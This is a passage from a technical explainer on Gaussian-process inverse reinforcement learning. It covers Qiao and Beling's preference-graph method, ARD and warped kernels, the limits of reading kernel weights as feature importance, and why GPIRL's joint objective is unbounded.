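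The estimate of 0.40 is better than 1.08 if the features that make A and B look alike are the ones the expert cares about. In that case, the 8–2 split was partly luck, and the prior correctly reduces the estimate. But if the expert responds to a feature on which A and B differ, and the kernel gives that feature little weight, the prior suppresses a real preference. More demonstrations of the same choice can make up for a misleading kernel. With 80 choices of A and 20 of B, the equation for a correlation of 0.9 becomes $80 - 100\,\sigma(d) = 5d$. This is ten times the uncorrelated equation for 8 and 2, so the gap is 1.08 again. With a correlation of 0.9, it therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations to reach the same estimate.

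## How can preferences between actions be used instead?

When an expert takes one of five available actions, GPIRL fits the probability of that choice among all five. One can also read the choice as four comparisons, in which the expert preferred the chosen action to each of the others. Qiao and Beling learn the reward from such comparisons in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, presented at a control conference in mid-2011. They also call their algorithm GPIRL, but it models the expert and sets the kernel differently, so "the preference-graph method" is a safer name for it.

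### Optimality as a set of inequalities

Qiao and Beling begin with a simple case. The environment has finitely many states, the observer knows the expert's action in every one of them, and the expert never makes a mistake. Ng and Russell had shown that a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a vector $r$ of state rewards exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

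Here $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ is the matrix for taking action $a$ everywhere. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r$ is the vector of state values. Each row of the inequality therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high after the expert's action as after $a$. The reward of the current state cancels because the expert receives it whichever action it takes.

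For the three-cell corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, where the expert walks right and then stays on green, the whole system reduces to two inequalities:

$$r_{\text{green}} \ge r_{\text{blue}}, \qquad 0.1\,r_{\text{blue}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{green}} \ge r_{\text{white}}.$$

Infinitely many rewards satisfy these, including zero everywhere. To choose among them, Qiao and Beling give $r$ a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The likelihood is 1 for a reward that satisfies the inequalities and 0 for any other, so the posterior is the prior with the forbidden region cut away. The MAP estimate solves

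$$\min_r\ \tfrac12 (r-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu) \quad \text{subject to the inequalities,}$$

with an upper and a lower bound on the rewards as well. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves without any risk of a local optimum.

The estimate depends heavily on the prior mean $\mu$. Suppose $\mu$ is 1 on blue and 0 on the other cells, with independent rewards of unit variance. The nearest permitted reward is 0.5 on both blue and green and 0 on white. This is closer to the truth than the prior mean, but blue and green tie. Ties occur whenever the prior mean conflicts with the demonstrations, because the nearest permitted point then lies on the boundary of the permitted region, where some other action is as good as the expert's. If the prior mean is zero, the estimate is zero everywhere, which is the degenerate reward that a prior was meant to rule out. Qiao and Beling's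 program has strict inequalities, which forbid ties, but then it has no exact minimum, since some permitted reward always lies a little closer to the boundary. In practice the solver needs a minimum margin.

The program also needs the complete policy. For states with no observed expert action, Qiao and Beling suggest averaging the transition probabilities over all actions, an approach they call naive. A mistake by the expert would become a hard constraint, just like a correct action.

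### A graph of preferences at each state

The Gaussian-process version drops both requirements. Its reward $r_a(s)$ depends on the action as well as the state. Each action has an independent, zero-mean GP over the state features, with its own kernel. With five actions and 60 observed states, there are 300 unknown rewards.

Making the reward depend on the action adds to the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues showed that such a reward has one free number per state even when the observer knows the entire policy, and the prior has to determine all of these numbers. The GPs are also independent, so under the prior, evidence that moving right has a high reward in some state has no effect on the reward for staying there.

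The data consist of one small graph for each observed state. Its nodes are the actions, with those the expert took there in the top layer and the rest in the bottom layer. An arrow from each top action to each bottom action marks a strict preference, and a two-way link between each pair of top actions marks a tie. Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay, and from one square it went right in one demonstration and up in another. The graph for that square has one link between right and up, and six arrows from those two actions to each of the other three.

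An arrow from $u$ to $v$ means that $Q(s,u)$ should exceed $Q(s,v)$. To allow for mistakes, Qiao and Beling add independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each Q-value before the comparison. The difference then has noise of variance $2\sigma^2$, and the probability of the arrow is

$$P(u \to v) = \Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,u)-Q(s,v)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Statisticians call this a probit model. Equal Q-values give a probability of 50%, a gap of $\sigma$ gives 76% and a gap of $3\sigma$ gives 98%.

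The formula comes from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They studied how to learn a hidden function from comparisons alone, such as a reader's preference for labelling a news story "sports" over "politics". In the version for labels, each label has its own GP, and each item comes with a graph of preferences among the labels. Qiao and Beling replace items with states and labels with actions. Their main change is to compare Q-values, whereas Chu and Ghahramani compare the hidden functions directly at a single item. A Q-value includes the rewards of all the states that follow, so a preference observed in one state is also evidence about rewards elsewhere.

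That would normally require solving the MDP for every candidate reward, as GPIRL does. Qiao and Beling avoid it by assuming that after the first action the expert goes back to the observed policy. The Q-values are then

$$Q(s,a) = r_a(s) + \gamma\,P_{as}\,(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r_{a^*},$$

where $P_{as}$ is the row of transition probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_{a^*}$ and $r_{a^*}$ hold the transitions and rewards for the observed actions. Nothing is lost if the observed policy is optimal, because a policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation from it improves the return. The matrix inverse does not depend on the reward, so a computer can calculate it once, and every Q-value is a linear function of the unknown rewards. The price is that the matrices cover only the observed states. Whatever an action might earn in states where nobody saw the expert is missing from its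 Q-value.

The likelihood of a whole graph multiplies the probabilities of its arrows as if the comparisons were independent. They aren't quite, because the comparisons at one state share the noise on the chosen action. For the corridor's blue cell, with ordinary Q-values of 9, 8.1 and 7.29 and $\sigma = 1$, the product of two arrows gives 65% for moving right, 19% for staying and 3% for moving left. The remaining 13% belongs to circular preferences, such as right over stay, stay over left and left over right, under which no action is best. This has little effect on the ranking of the actions, but it means that the product isn't the probability that the expert would choose a given action.

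Ties have a likelihood of their own, which Qiao and Beling introduced:

$$P(u \leftrightarrow v) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac12\big(Q(s,u)-Q(s,v)\big)^2\right).$$

The model puts a squared penalty on the difference between two actions that the expert took in the same state. The penalty's width is fixed, but the model learns the noise level $\sigma$ of the arrows.

The tie rule discards how often the expert chose each action. In the earlier example with two options, the expert chose A eight times and B twice. Both actions go into the top layer, so the graph contains a single tie and no arrows, and the fitted reward gap is exactly zero, whereas GPIRL with uncorrelated rewards estimated a gap of 1.08. An expert who picks A 99 times and B once by accident produces the same graph as one who alternates between them. The probit noise cannot correct this, because the mistake has already changed which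 comparisons the graph contains. The maximum-entropy likelihood makes better use of the data when experts make occasional errors and we observe them many times in the same state.

### Fitting the rewards and the kernel

For given hyperparameters, the MAP estimate of the rewards minimises

$$U(r) = \tfrac12\sum_a r_a^\top K_a^{-1} r_a + \tfrac12\sum_{\text{ties}}\big(Q(s,u)-Q(s,v)\big)^2 - \sum_{\text{arrows}} \log\Phi(z),$$

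where $K_a$ is the kernel matrix for action $a$ and $z$ is the scaled gap inside the probit formula. All three parts are convex. The first is a quadratic form, the second is a sum of squares of linear functions, and $-\log\Phi$ is a convex function of a quantity that is linear in $r$. So $U$ has a single minimum, and Qiao and Beling find it with Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of $U$ to jump towards the minimum at each step. At the minimum,

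$$\hat r_a = K_a \nabla_{r_a} \log P(\text{graphs}\,|\,\hat r),$$

which has the same form as the fitted reward in GPIRL, a kernel-weighted sum of slopes of the likelihood.

The convexity covers the rewards only. The hyperparameters are the kernel settings and the noise level $\sigma$, and Qiao and Beling choose them by maximising an approximation to the evidence. The probit terms make the integral in the exact evidence intractable. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate $\hat r$, with the same curvature there. The integral then has a closed form:

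$$\log P(\text{graphs}\,|\,\theta) \approx -U(\hat r) - \tfrac12\log|I + K\Pi|,$$

where $\Pi$ contains the second derivatives of the tie and arrow terms. The first part scores the best reward, and the second is the complexity penalty, which here grows with the amount by which the data narrow the prior.

One comparison is enough to check the accuracy. An expert prefers A to B once, both rewards have independent standard normal priors, and $\sigma = 1$. With $z = (r_A - r_B)/\sqrt2$, the function to minimise is $\tfrac12 z^2 - \log\Phi(z)$. Its minimum is at $z \approx 0.506$, so the fitted gap is about 0.72 and the fitted probability of preferring A is 69%. The Laplace formula gives

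$$\frac{0.694 \times e^{-0.128}}{\sqrt{1.512}} \approx 0.496.$$

The exact evidence is 0.5 because the prior treats A and B alike. The approximation's error is under 1% here, and Qiao and Beling expect it to improve with more data.

This method averages over the rewards, even if only approximately, which gives it some of the protection against overfitting that GPIRL loses by maximising over the inducing rewards and the kernel together. Qiao and Beling (2013), in *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model*, describe the fit as a loop that alternates between finding the best rewards for the current hyperparameters and improving the hyperparameters.

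The kernel itself is much less ambitious than GPIRL's. For each action it is a squared exponential with one scale $\kappa_a$,

$$k_a(s,s') = \exp\left(-\tfrac12\kappa_a|s-s'|^2\right),$$

plus a separate noise variance on each state's own reward. (The 2011 paper prints the exponent without its minus sign, but the 2013 paper describes a covariance that falls with distance.) Since the same $\kappa_a$ multiplies every feature, the method cannot learn that one feature matters more than another. Suppose states have ten yes-or-no features and the expert cares about one of them. Two states that agree on that feature but differ on five others have a correlation of 0.08 when $\kappa_a = 1$. Two states that differ only on the feature that matters have a correlation of 0.61. No value of $\kappa_a$ reverses that order, so the prior will always treat the wrong pair as more alike.

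In 2005, Chu and Ghahramani had already described a kernel that fixes this limitation by giving each feature a separate weight, along with the gradients for fitting kernel settings to the Laplace evidence. Qiao and Beling did not use it in their 2011 implementation, but their likelihood allows it, so the limitation could be removed.

### Gridworlds and a car in a valley

Qiao and Beling tested both of their methods on gridworlds, where an agent must reach a goal square. A move succeeds with probability 0.65, goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.15. They compared their methods with Ng and Russell's linear method from 2000.

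Given the expert's complete policy, all three methods found rewards whose optimal policy matched it exactly. Qiao and Beling then measured how long a reinforcement learner took to find that policy from each learned reward. On a 30 by 30 grid, it took 35 seconds on average with the preference-graph reward, 64 with the quadratic program's reward and 75 with the linear method's reward. On a 10 by 10 grid, it took 1.2 seconds with the preference-graph reward and 2.6 with the linear method's. These times exclude the time needed to infer the rewards. Qiao and Beling suggest that their rewards give the learner more feedback on the way to the goal, which is plausible for a smooth reward, but they did not test it.

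The second test used between 5 and 100 demonstrations. Each learned reward was used to solve 1,000 new gridworld problems with random starting positions, and the score was the share in which the apprentice reached the teacher's goal. The preference-graph method scored higher than the linear one, especially with few demonstrations, and its scores varied less. The score is lenient, though, because reaching the goal by a long detour counts as a success, whereas the expected value difference would have penalized the detour.

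The most demanding test involved an underpowered car at the bottom of a U-shaped valley. The car can't drive straight to the goal and has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The features were the car's position and velocity, divided into 60 or 120 states. The learner observed the expert in only half of these states, and the GP had to predict the rewards of the rest. A reinforcement learner trained on the resulting reward soon escaped in about as few steps as one trained on the true reward. With only two features, and assuming that the sampled states were spread across the valley, most of the missing states had an observed neighbour close by, so a kernel with a single scale is adequate there.

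These results are decent evidence that the method works on problems with up to 900 states and needs fewer demonstrations than the oldest linear method. They don't show whether comparisons are a better basis for IRL than action probabilities, because Qiao and Beling didn't test the method against the maximum-entropy method of 2008. They also didn't vary how often the expert makes mistakes, which the probit noise is meant to account for.

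Later applications mostly used the learned rewards to tell agents apart. In the 2013 paper, Qiao and Beling fed reward vectors to standard clustering and classification algorithms and reported better recognition than with statistics of the raw behaviour. *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, a University of Virginia dissertation, reported using this approach to identify traders from real market data with more than 95% accuracy. Such a classifier only needs rewards that differ consistently between agents, so it can work even if the rewards are wrong. In one of the 2013 experiments, the agents followed rules of thumb rather than maximising a reward in an MDP. In *Gaussian processes non-linear inverse reinforcement learning*, Qiao and Lin (2021) returned to recovering rewards, combining the preference-graph model with learning of unknown transition probabilities. They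 reported that it beat prevailing IRL methods with fewer demonstrations, in both discrete and continuous state spaces.

### Asking people to compare

Chu and Ghahramani's model has been used for longer where people state their preferences directly, so that comparisons need not be inferred from actions. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), a robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. A GP over features of the whole trajectory, again with a single scale, replaces the state reward, so the fit involves no Q-values. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the algorithm picks the pair with the highest expected information, one whose answer the model cannot predict but the person should find easy. Ten people taught a robot a version of mini-golf, answering 15 questions per method. The GP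 with chosen questions predicted 74% of their answers to further questions, against 62% for both a linear reward with its own chosen questions and a GP with random ones. Each person answered only five of these test questions, but the robot's final shot was also rated highest with this method, at 6.9 out of 9, against 3.4 for the linear reward and 5.1 for the GP with random questions. A linear reward could never favour a target in the middle of the range. The GP's features still had to be few and designed by hand. The group's *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (2023) adds a faster variant for finding only the best trajectory. In *LILO* (2025), a language model turns a person's written feedback into pairwise preferences, and a GP with Chu and Ghahramani's 2005 likelihood learns from those. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences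 and Numerical Data* (2026) combines comparisons with numerical measurements, which give direct readings of the objective that demonstrations do not provide.

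## How does the kernel decide which features count?

Unlike the preference-graph method, GPIRL gives each feature its own weight in the kernel. Levine and colleagues use the ARD kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \beta \exp\left(-\tfrac12 \sum_k \Lambda_{kk}\,(x_k - x'_k)^2\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the overall variance of the reward, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the relevance weights. A relevance weight is one over the square of a length-scale, so a large weight means the reward can change over a short distance along that feature.

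### What a weight does to two states

Take three states with two features, the distance in cells to the nearest blue object and to the nearest green one: $A = (1,1)$, $B = (1,6)$ and $C = (4,1)$. $A$ and $B$ differ only in their distance to green, and $A$ and $C$ only in their distance to blue. With $\beta = 1$, the kernel gives these similarities:

| Weight on blue | Weight on green | Similarity of A and B | Similarity of A and C |
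|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

For $A$ and $B$ in the first row, the sum in the exponent is $0.001 \times 5^2 = 0.025$, and $\exp(-0.0125) \approx 0.99$. The difference between their rewards then has a prior standard deviation of only 0.16. A difference of 1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero, so the fitted reward has to be almost the same at both. Whatever the demonstrations show about the reward at $A$ therefore also applies at $B$, which is five cells further from green. The difference between $A$ and $C$ has a prior standard deviation of 1.34, so the reward can rise or fall with the distance to blue.

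In the second row, $A$ and $B$ are nearly independent. Knowing only that $A$ has a reward of 2, the learner predicts 0.004 for $B$. The reward can now depend on green, but the learner needs separate evidence near $B$ to find out how. A low weight on a feature lets the learner use fewer demonstrations if the feature is irrelevant, but makes it miss a real difference in reward if the feature is relevant.

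The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the kernel has one factor per feature. Cai (2026) uses this in *Sparsity by Default*, a survey of ARD, to explain how the kernel drops a feature. As the feature's weight goes to zero, its factor goes to 1 and stops affecting the product. Because the factors are multiplied, a large difference on one heavily weighted feature makes two states dissimilar, even if they match on every other feature.

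### How demonstrations move the weights

Suppose an expert chooses ten times between $A$ and $B$, as in the earlier two-option example. We can compare the two rows of the table by their evidence.

If the expert chooses $A$ all ten times, the evidence is about 0.062 with the large green weight and 0.0013 with the small one, a factor of 49. The small weight makes $A$ and $B$ nearly identical to the kernel, so their rewards are unlikely to differ enough to produce such a consistent preference. If the expert chooses each state five times, the evidence favors the small weight, but only by a factor of 2.3, because equal rewards are also possible under the large weight, just less likely. A clear preference therefore raises a weight faster than indifference lowers it.

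Two terms in GPIRL's objective move the feature weights in the same directions as averaging over the rewards at its inducing points would, although GPIRL does not do that averaging. The term $-\tfrac12 u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}u$ is very negative when similar points have different rewards. If the demonstrations require $A$ to be worth more than $B$, raising the green weight makes this term less negative. The term $-\tfrac12\log|K_{uu}|$ is larger when the points are more correlated, so it lowers any weight that does not help explain the demonstrations.

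In ordinary regression the separation can be dramatic. Cai generated 120 measurements of a function that depended on one of two inputs. The fitted length-scales were about 1.7 for the relevant input and 140 for the irrelevant one, which correspond to weights of roughly 0.35 and 0.00005. The second weight is tiny but not zero, so ARD on its own ranks features without selecting a definite subset. (GPIRL adds a penalty that favours weights near zero.)

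Demonstrations can change a feature's weight only if the feature varies among the states that the expert visited or could have visited. If every state in a building is equally far from green, the green weight has no effect on the rewards there, so the demonstrations contain no information about it. The prior then sets the weight, and that value affects rewards only in other buildings, where the distance to green varies.

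### A kernel for abrupt steps

Many rewards change at a threshold. Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on an "objectworld", a grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell's true reward is positive if the cell is within three cells of one colour and within two cells of a second, negative if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise. The reward is therefore flat except for jumps where these conditions start or stop being met.

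The ARD kernel fits such a reward badly because it depends only on the difference between two feature values. With a weight of 0.5, states at distances 2 and 4 from an object have a similarity of 0.37, and so do states at distances 4 and 6, even if the reward jumps at 3 and is constant beyond it. Raising the weight to allow the jump also lets the reward vary where it should be constant, and lowering it smooths out the jump.

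Levine and colleagues' warped kernel first passes each feature through a sigmoid,

$$w_k(x_k) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{x_k - m_k}{\ell_k}\right)},$$

and then applies the ARD kernel to the results, with a small noise term to keep the kernel matrix invertible. The centre $m_k$ marks where the reward may change quickly, and the scale $\ell_k$ controls the width of that region. Take a centre of 3 and a scale of 0.3. Distances of 2, 4 and 6 become 0.034, 0.966 and almost exactly 1. The span from 4 to 6 shrinks to 0.03, while the equally long span from 2 to 4 becomes 0.93, which is 27 times as large. With a weight of 10 on the warped feature, and ignoring the noise term, states at distances 4 and 6 have a similarity of 0.99, and states at 2 and 4 have a similarity of 0.01.

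The warp determines only where the reward can change. Within that region the reward can go up, down or both, so using the warp is not the same as fitting a sigmoid to the reward, as Levine and colleagues point out.

Warping adds three parameters per feature: the centre, the scale and a setting that increases the noise in the tails of the sigmoid. These parameters make the search harder. As the scale shrinks, moving the centre stops affecting the objective, so a centre in the wrong place gets stuck there. For a state 1.5 cells from the centre, shifting the centre changes the warped feature about 7,000 times less at a scale of 0.1 than at a scale of 0.3. Levine and colleagues use a few random restarts to reduce the problem.

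A designer can avoid the warp by supplying the thresholds as features. The objectworld experiments also used yes-or-no features, one for each combination of colour and possible cut-off distance. A grid 32 cells wide with two inner and two outer colours has four continuous distance features, or 128 yes-or-no features. With the yes-or-no features, the plain ARD kernel can represent the jumps by putting weight on the right cut-offs, so Levine and colleagues used the warped kernel only for the continuous distances.

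The warped kernel suits the objectworld well because each relevant distance has exactly one threshold. A driver who likes to stay between two and five car-lengths behind the next car has two thresholds on the same distance. One narrow sigmoid cannot give high resolution at both, and with a wide one the warped kernel loses most of its advantage over the plain kernel. A second copy of the feature with its own centre would solve this, if the designer foresaw the need.

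### What other kernels assume

A linear kernel assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and it can learn from few examples when that is true. Levine and Koltun compared a linear reward with a GP reward on tasks whose true reward had a peak in the centre surrounded by four pits. In a navigation task, the linear version needed fewer examples when it was given 25 bump-shaped features on a grid, which add up to a good approximation of that reward. When the only features were the coordinates of a robot arm's tip, the GP version learned the reward and the linear one failed. Their method can also add a linear part to the GP to handle steady trends, leaving the rest to the GP.

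The Matérn family assumes less smoothness. Its kernels use the same weighted distance as ARD,

$$\rho(x,x') = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \Lambda_{kk}(x_k-x'_k)^2},$$

but replace the squared exponential with a function such as $\beta(1+\sqrt3\,\rho)\exp(-\sqrt3\,\rho)$. Functions drawn from this prior have a slope everywhere, but the slope can change much more suddenly than under the squared exponential. Similarity also dies away more slowly: at three length-scales it is 0.034, against 0.011 for the squared exponential. This could suit a reward with kinks, but the Matérn kernel seems not to have been tried as a prior on the reward itself. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) does use one, but for a different job. The GP there models how well each setting of a reward's parameters explains the demonstrations, and helps choose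 which setting to try next.

An additive kernel is a sum of kernels that each depend on one feature. It assumes that each feature contributes its own amount to the reward, possibly nonlinearly, regardless of the other features. This assumption fails in the police example for the same reason that a linear reward does. Suppose we know that driving slowly is worth 0 both near the police and away from them, and that driving fast away from them is worth 1. Under an additive prior, driving fast near the police must then be worth 1, with no uncertainty.

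A product kernel, such as ARD, makes a weaker prediction. If a difference in either feature alone reduces the similarity to 0.5, the prediction for driving fast near the police has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.56. Both kernels' predictions are wrong, since the driver slows down, but demonstrations near the police can easily correct the product kernel's. To correct the other kernel's, the model would have to change one of the three rewards it already had right.

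Additive kernels have a large advantage when their assumption holds. With 20 yes-or-no features, an additive reward has 21 free parameters, whereas a product kernel allows a separate reward for each of about a million combinations. Cai describes a compromise that adds products of pairs, triples and so on, with a learned variance for each order of interaction. Pairs would be enough for the police example. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) uses additive rewards for IRL without a GP. It builds each feature's contribution from soft decision trees, so a person can plot the contributions one at a time.

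Products can also combine kernels of different kinds. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) learns rewards that depend on both state and action. For Atari games, its prior multiplies a kernel over actions by a weighted mixture of kernels over images, so two situations are similar only if both their actions and their images are similar. Qiao and Beling come close to the extreme case, in which different actions have zero similarity. For lower-dimensional tasks, Bajgar and colleagues use an ARD kernel on standardised features, but they do not fit its hyperparameters by separately maximising the evidence, so the method does not determine relevance automatically.

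| Kernel | What it assumes about the reward | Use as a reward prior in IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A weighted sum of the features | Levine and Koltun add linear features to a GP |
| ARD squared exponential | Very smooth, with any interaction possible | GPIRL and several later methods |
| Warped ARD | Fast change around one threshold per feature | GPIRL with continuous features |
| Matérn | Continuous, with sudden changes of slope | None found; used only over reward parameters |
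| Additive | Each feature contributes separately | Tried with decision trees, not with a GP |
| State kernel times action kernel | Similar only if both state and action are similar | Bajgar and colleagues, on Atari |

All of these kernels depend on the features supplied, except when the model learns its own, as in the deep method of Jin and colleagues.

### Are the weights a measure of importance?

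Levine and colleagues present GPIRL as also "determining the relevance of each feature to the expert's policy". The fitted weights can be read as a ranking of what the expert cares about only with considerable caution.

The kernel's feature weights depend on the units of the features. Suppose the weight on the distance to blue is 0.5 when we measure it in cells, and each cell is 5 metres wide. If we measure the distance in metres, the same kernel has a weight of $0.5/25 = 0.02$. Standardising every feature to unit variance, as Cai advises, makes the weights comparable, but they still depend on which states we use to compute the variance. The choice of units can even change the reward that GPIRL fits, because its sparsity penalty on a weight, $\log(\Lambda_{kk}+1)$, falls from 0.41 to 0.02 in this example.

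Correlated features cause a more serious problem. If a building has a lamp above every green object and nowhere else, the distance to a lamp always equals the distance to green, and the kernel depends only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.5 and 0 then give the same rewards as 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 each, so all three fit the demonstrations equally well. The sparsity penalty favours putting all the weight on one feature (a penalty of 0.41, against 0.45 for an even split), but it is the same whether that feature is green or lamps, so the starting point of the search may decide. In another building, where the lamps hang elsewhere, a reward that depends on lamps will send the robot to the wrong places.

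The weights can also fail to identify the quantity that matters when it combines several features. For example, a driver may care about the difference between the car's speed and the speed of traffic. If the two speeds are separate features, ARD can only show that both are relevant. Cai notes that replacing the diagonal $\Lambda$ with a full matrix would allow for such combinations, but the weights would then no longer belong to single features.

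Even with independent, standardised features, ARD favours nonlinear effects over linear ones. Piironen and Vehtari (2015) showed this in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* with a regression problem whose output was the sum of eight sine curves, one per input, plus noise. Each curve contributed the same variance, so all eight inputs were equally important, but the slowest curve was almost a straight line over the range of its input and the fastest completed a full wave. Piironen and Vehtari fitted an ARD kernel to 300 points by maximising the evidence and averaged the results over 200 data sets. The inputs with almost linear effects were far less relevant, as measured by inverse length-scale, than those with wavy effects.

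A length-scale measures how quickly a function bends, not how much it changes overall, so a steep straight line can have a long length-scale. Suppose a robot's reward falls steadily with distance from a charger, by 20 over the length of a building, and drops by 1 at the edge of a rug. The charger determines most of the robot's routes, but the rug may well get the higher weight because the reward changes abruptly at its edge.

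*Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (Paananen, Piironen and colleagues, 2017) found the same bias and also found that the rankings are unstable. On Boston house prices, ARD ranked three different inputs first about equally often across 50 random training sets, while the paper's two proposed alternatives chose one other input most of the time. This happens partly because data determine the length-scales poorly. A function that varies gently over the observed range can come from a moderate length-scale and a moderate variance, or from a longer length-scale and a larger variance. Cai discusses a theorem for the Matérn family under which even unlimited data from a bounded region cannot separate length-scale from variance, although the predictions may be excellent.

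Weak effects are harder to detect when there are many irrelevant features. Cai fitted an ARD kernel to 150 points with three relevant inputs of decreasing strength and a growing number of irrelevant ones. With 40 inputs, the two strongest were still easy to identify, but the weakest was barely distinguishable from the irrelevant ones. This is consistent with GPIRL's good performance when Levine and colleagues added distractor colours, since their reward depended strongly on the two relevant colours.

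All this evidence comes from regression, where the outputs are measured. The bias towards nonlinear effects comes from the kernel, so it should carry over to IRL. Rewards in IRL are not measured, which can only make the weights less certain. This evidence is no reason to abandon the ARD kernel for prediction. Piironen and Vehtari say that separate length-scales often improve the fit, and they object only to treating them as measures of a feature's importance.

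### Better ways to measure relevance

Paananen and colleagues proposed two alternatives to ARD that test how a fitted GP's predictions respond to each feature. The KL method moves a single feature by a tiny amount at each training point and measures how much the predictive distribution changes. The VAR method varies the feature over the values it plausibly takes given the other features, and computes the variance of the predicted mean. On five real data sets, both methods produced better small models than ARD did, especially when the model could keep only a few features.

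The VAR method looks easier to apply to GPIRL because it needs only the predicted mean, which is all that GPIRL computes, whereas the KL method also uses the predictive variance. The VAR method also accounts for correlations between features. In the building with the lamps, it would not move a lamp away from its green object, because the two are never apart in the data. It would correctly show that neither feature adds anything once the other is known, but it could not identify which one the expert cares about.

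Neither method removes the bias completely. When the inputs in the eight-curve problem were uniformly distributed, both still ranked the wavy inputs higher, though by much less than ARD did. When the inputs were normally distributed, both ranked all eight about equally. Cai recommends a related score, the average squared slope of the prediction. This score also appears to be higher for rapidly varying functions, although Cai writes that it does not confuse rapid variation with a large effect. On inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, a straight line with unit variance has an average squared slope of 3, while a full sine wave with unit variance has one of $\pi^2 \approx 9.9$, more than three times as high for the same contribution.

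A quick check is to add a feature that is certainly irrelevant, such as a random number for each state, and fit the model again. The weight on this feature shows how large a weight can get by chance, and only features with weights well above it deserve attention. Cai prefers this to a fixed cut-off because it adapts to the data. It does not correct the bias against linear effects, so a feature with a lower weight may still matter.

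More thorough Bayesian methods estimate a distribution over the weights instead of a single best set. A "spike-and-slab" prior gives each weight some probability of being exactly zero, so the method produces a probability that each feature matters. Other priors keep the weights continuous but pull most of them strongly towards zero. According to Cai, such methods are worth the extra computation when there are many features. They take more computation in IRL than in regression, because evaluating GPIRL's likelihood for each new set of weights requires solving the soft Bellman equations again.

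Piironen and Vehtari propose fitting a full model with every input, then looking for a smaller model whose predictions stay as close as possible to the full model's. This avoids interpreting the weights. In the eight-curve problem, removing any one input caused about the same loss on average, which is correct. Searching over smaller models takes a lot of computation, but testing one feature at a time is manageable.

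In IRL, we can apply the same idea to behaviour. We fit the reward twice, once with all the features and once without the distance to green, and compare the two optimal policies by their return under the full reward. A large loss in return means the feature affects what the robot should do. A small loss is harder to interpret because it may hold only in the environment tested, as with the blue floor in the corridor.

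## What goes wrong when reward and kernel are fitted together?

GPIRL optimizes the inducing rewards $u$ and the kernel hyperparameters $\theta$ together. Without extra terms, the objective has no maximum, and a fit that sets every reward close to zero regardless of the demonstrations can score higher than any fit that explains them.

### An objective without a ceiling

The cause is the term $-\tfrac12\log|K_{uu}|$, which grows as the kernel matrix becomes singular. This happens when the kernel makes the reward at one inducing point an exact copy of the reward at another. For two inducing points with unit variance and correlation $\rho$, the determinant is $1-\rho^2$, so the term is 0.83 at $\rho=0.9$ and 3.11 at $\rho=0.999$, and it goes to infinity as $\rho$ approaches 1.

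Levine and colleagues explain on their poster that ordinary regression avoids this problem because it has measurement noise and has to fit fixed measurements. If two points have measured values of 1 and −1, a kernel that forces them to be equal fits very badly. In GPIRL the search also chooses the values $u$. It can shrink them to zero, and then the term $-\tfrac12 u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}u$ no longer penalises a singular kernel. The IRL term gets worse by only a limited amount, because when all rewards are zero the modelled expert picks every action with equal probability and the demonstrations still have a finite log likelihood. This limited loss can't offset the unlimited gain from making the kernel singular.

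The earlier example, in which the expert chose A eight times and B twice, shows the effect. For each correlation between the two options, the table gives the highest value of the joint objective, omitting a constant and any prior on the hyperparameters. It also gives the log evidence, which averages over the rewards instead.

| Correlation of A and B | Fitted probability of choosing A | Joint objective | Log evidence |
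|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | −5.4 | −6.1 |
| 0.9 | 60% | −5.5 | −6.5 |
| 0.99 | 51% | −4.9 | −6.9 |
| 0.999 | 50% | −3.8 | −6.9 |

At a correlation of 0.999, the model no longer reflects the expert's preference for A, yet this row has the highest joint objective, and higher correlations would raise the objective further. The log evidence, by contrast, is highest when the options are unrelated. As the correlation rises, it levels off at −6.9, the log probability of a given sequence of ten fair coin flips.

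The two columns differ because the joint objective depends on the height of a probability density. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 has a peak height of 0.4, and one with a standard deviation of 0.001 has a peak height of 400, but both have a total probability of 1. Averaging over the rewards uses that total, so a narrower prior gets no advantage from its taller peak.

Shrinking the overall variance $\beta$ has the same effect as raising the correlations, and the gain is larger with more inducing points. The objectworld experiments included fits to 32 demonstrations of eight steps each, with five actions to choose from at each step. Predicting all 256 steps perfectly would raise the log likelihood by only $256\log 5 \approx 412$ over giving every action equal probability. With 256 inducing points, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.04 gains as much without explaining any of the steps.

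### Noise and priors that keep the kernel healthy

Levine and colleagues made three additions to the method. One is noise on the positions of the inducing points in feature space. If each feature value has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference between two points increases by $2\sigma^2$ per feature, and the kernel becomes

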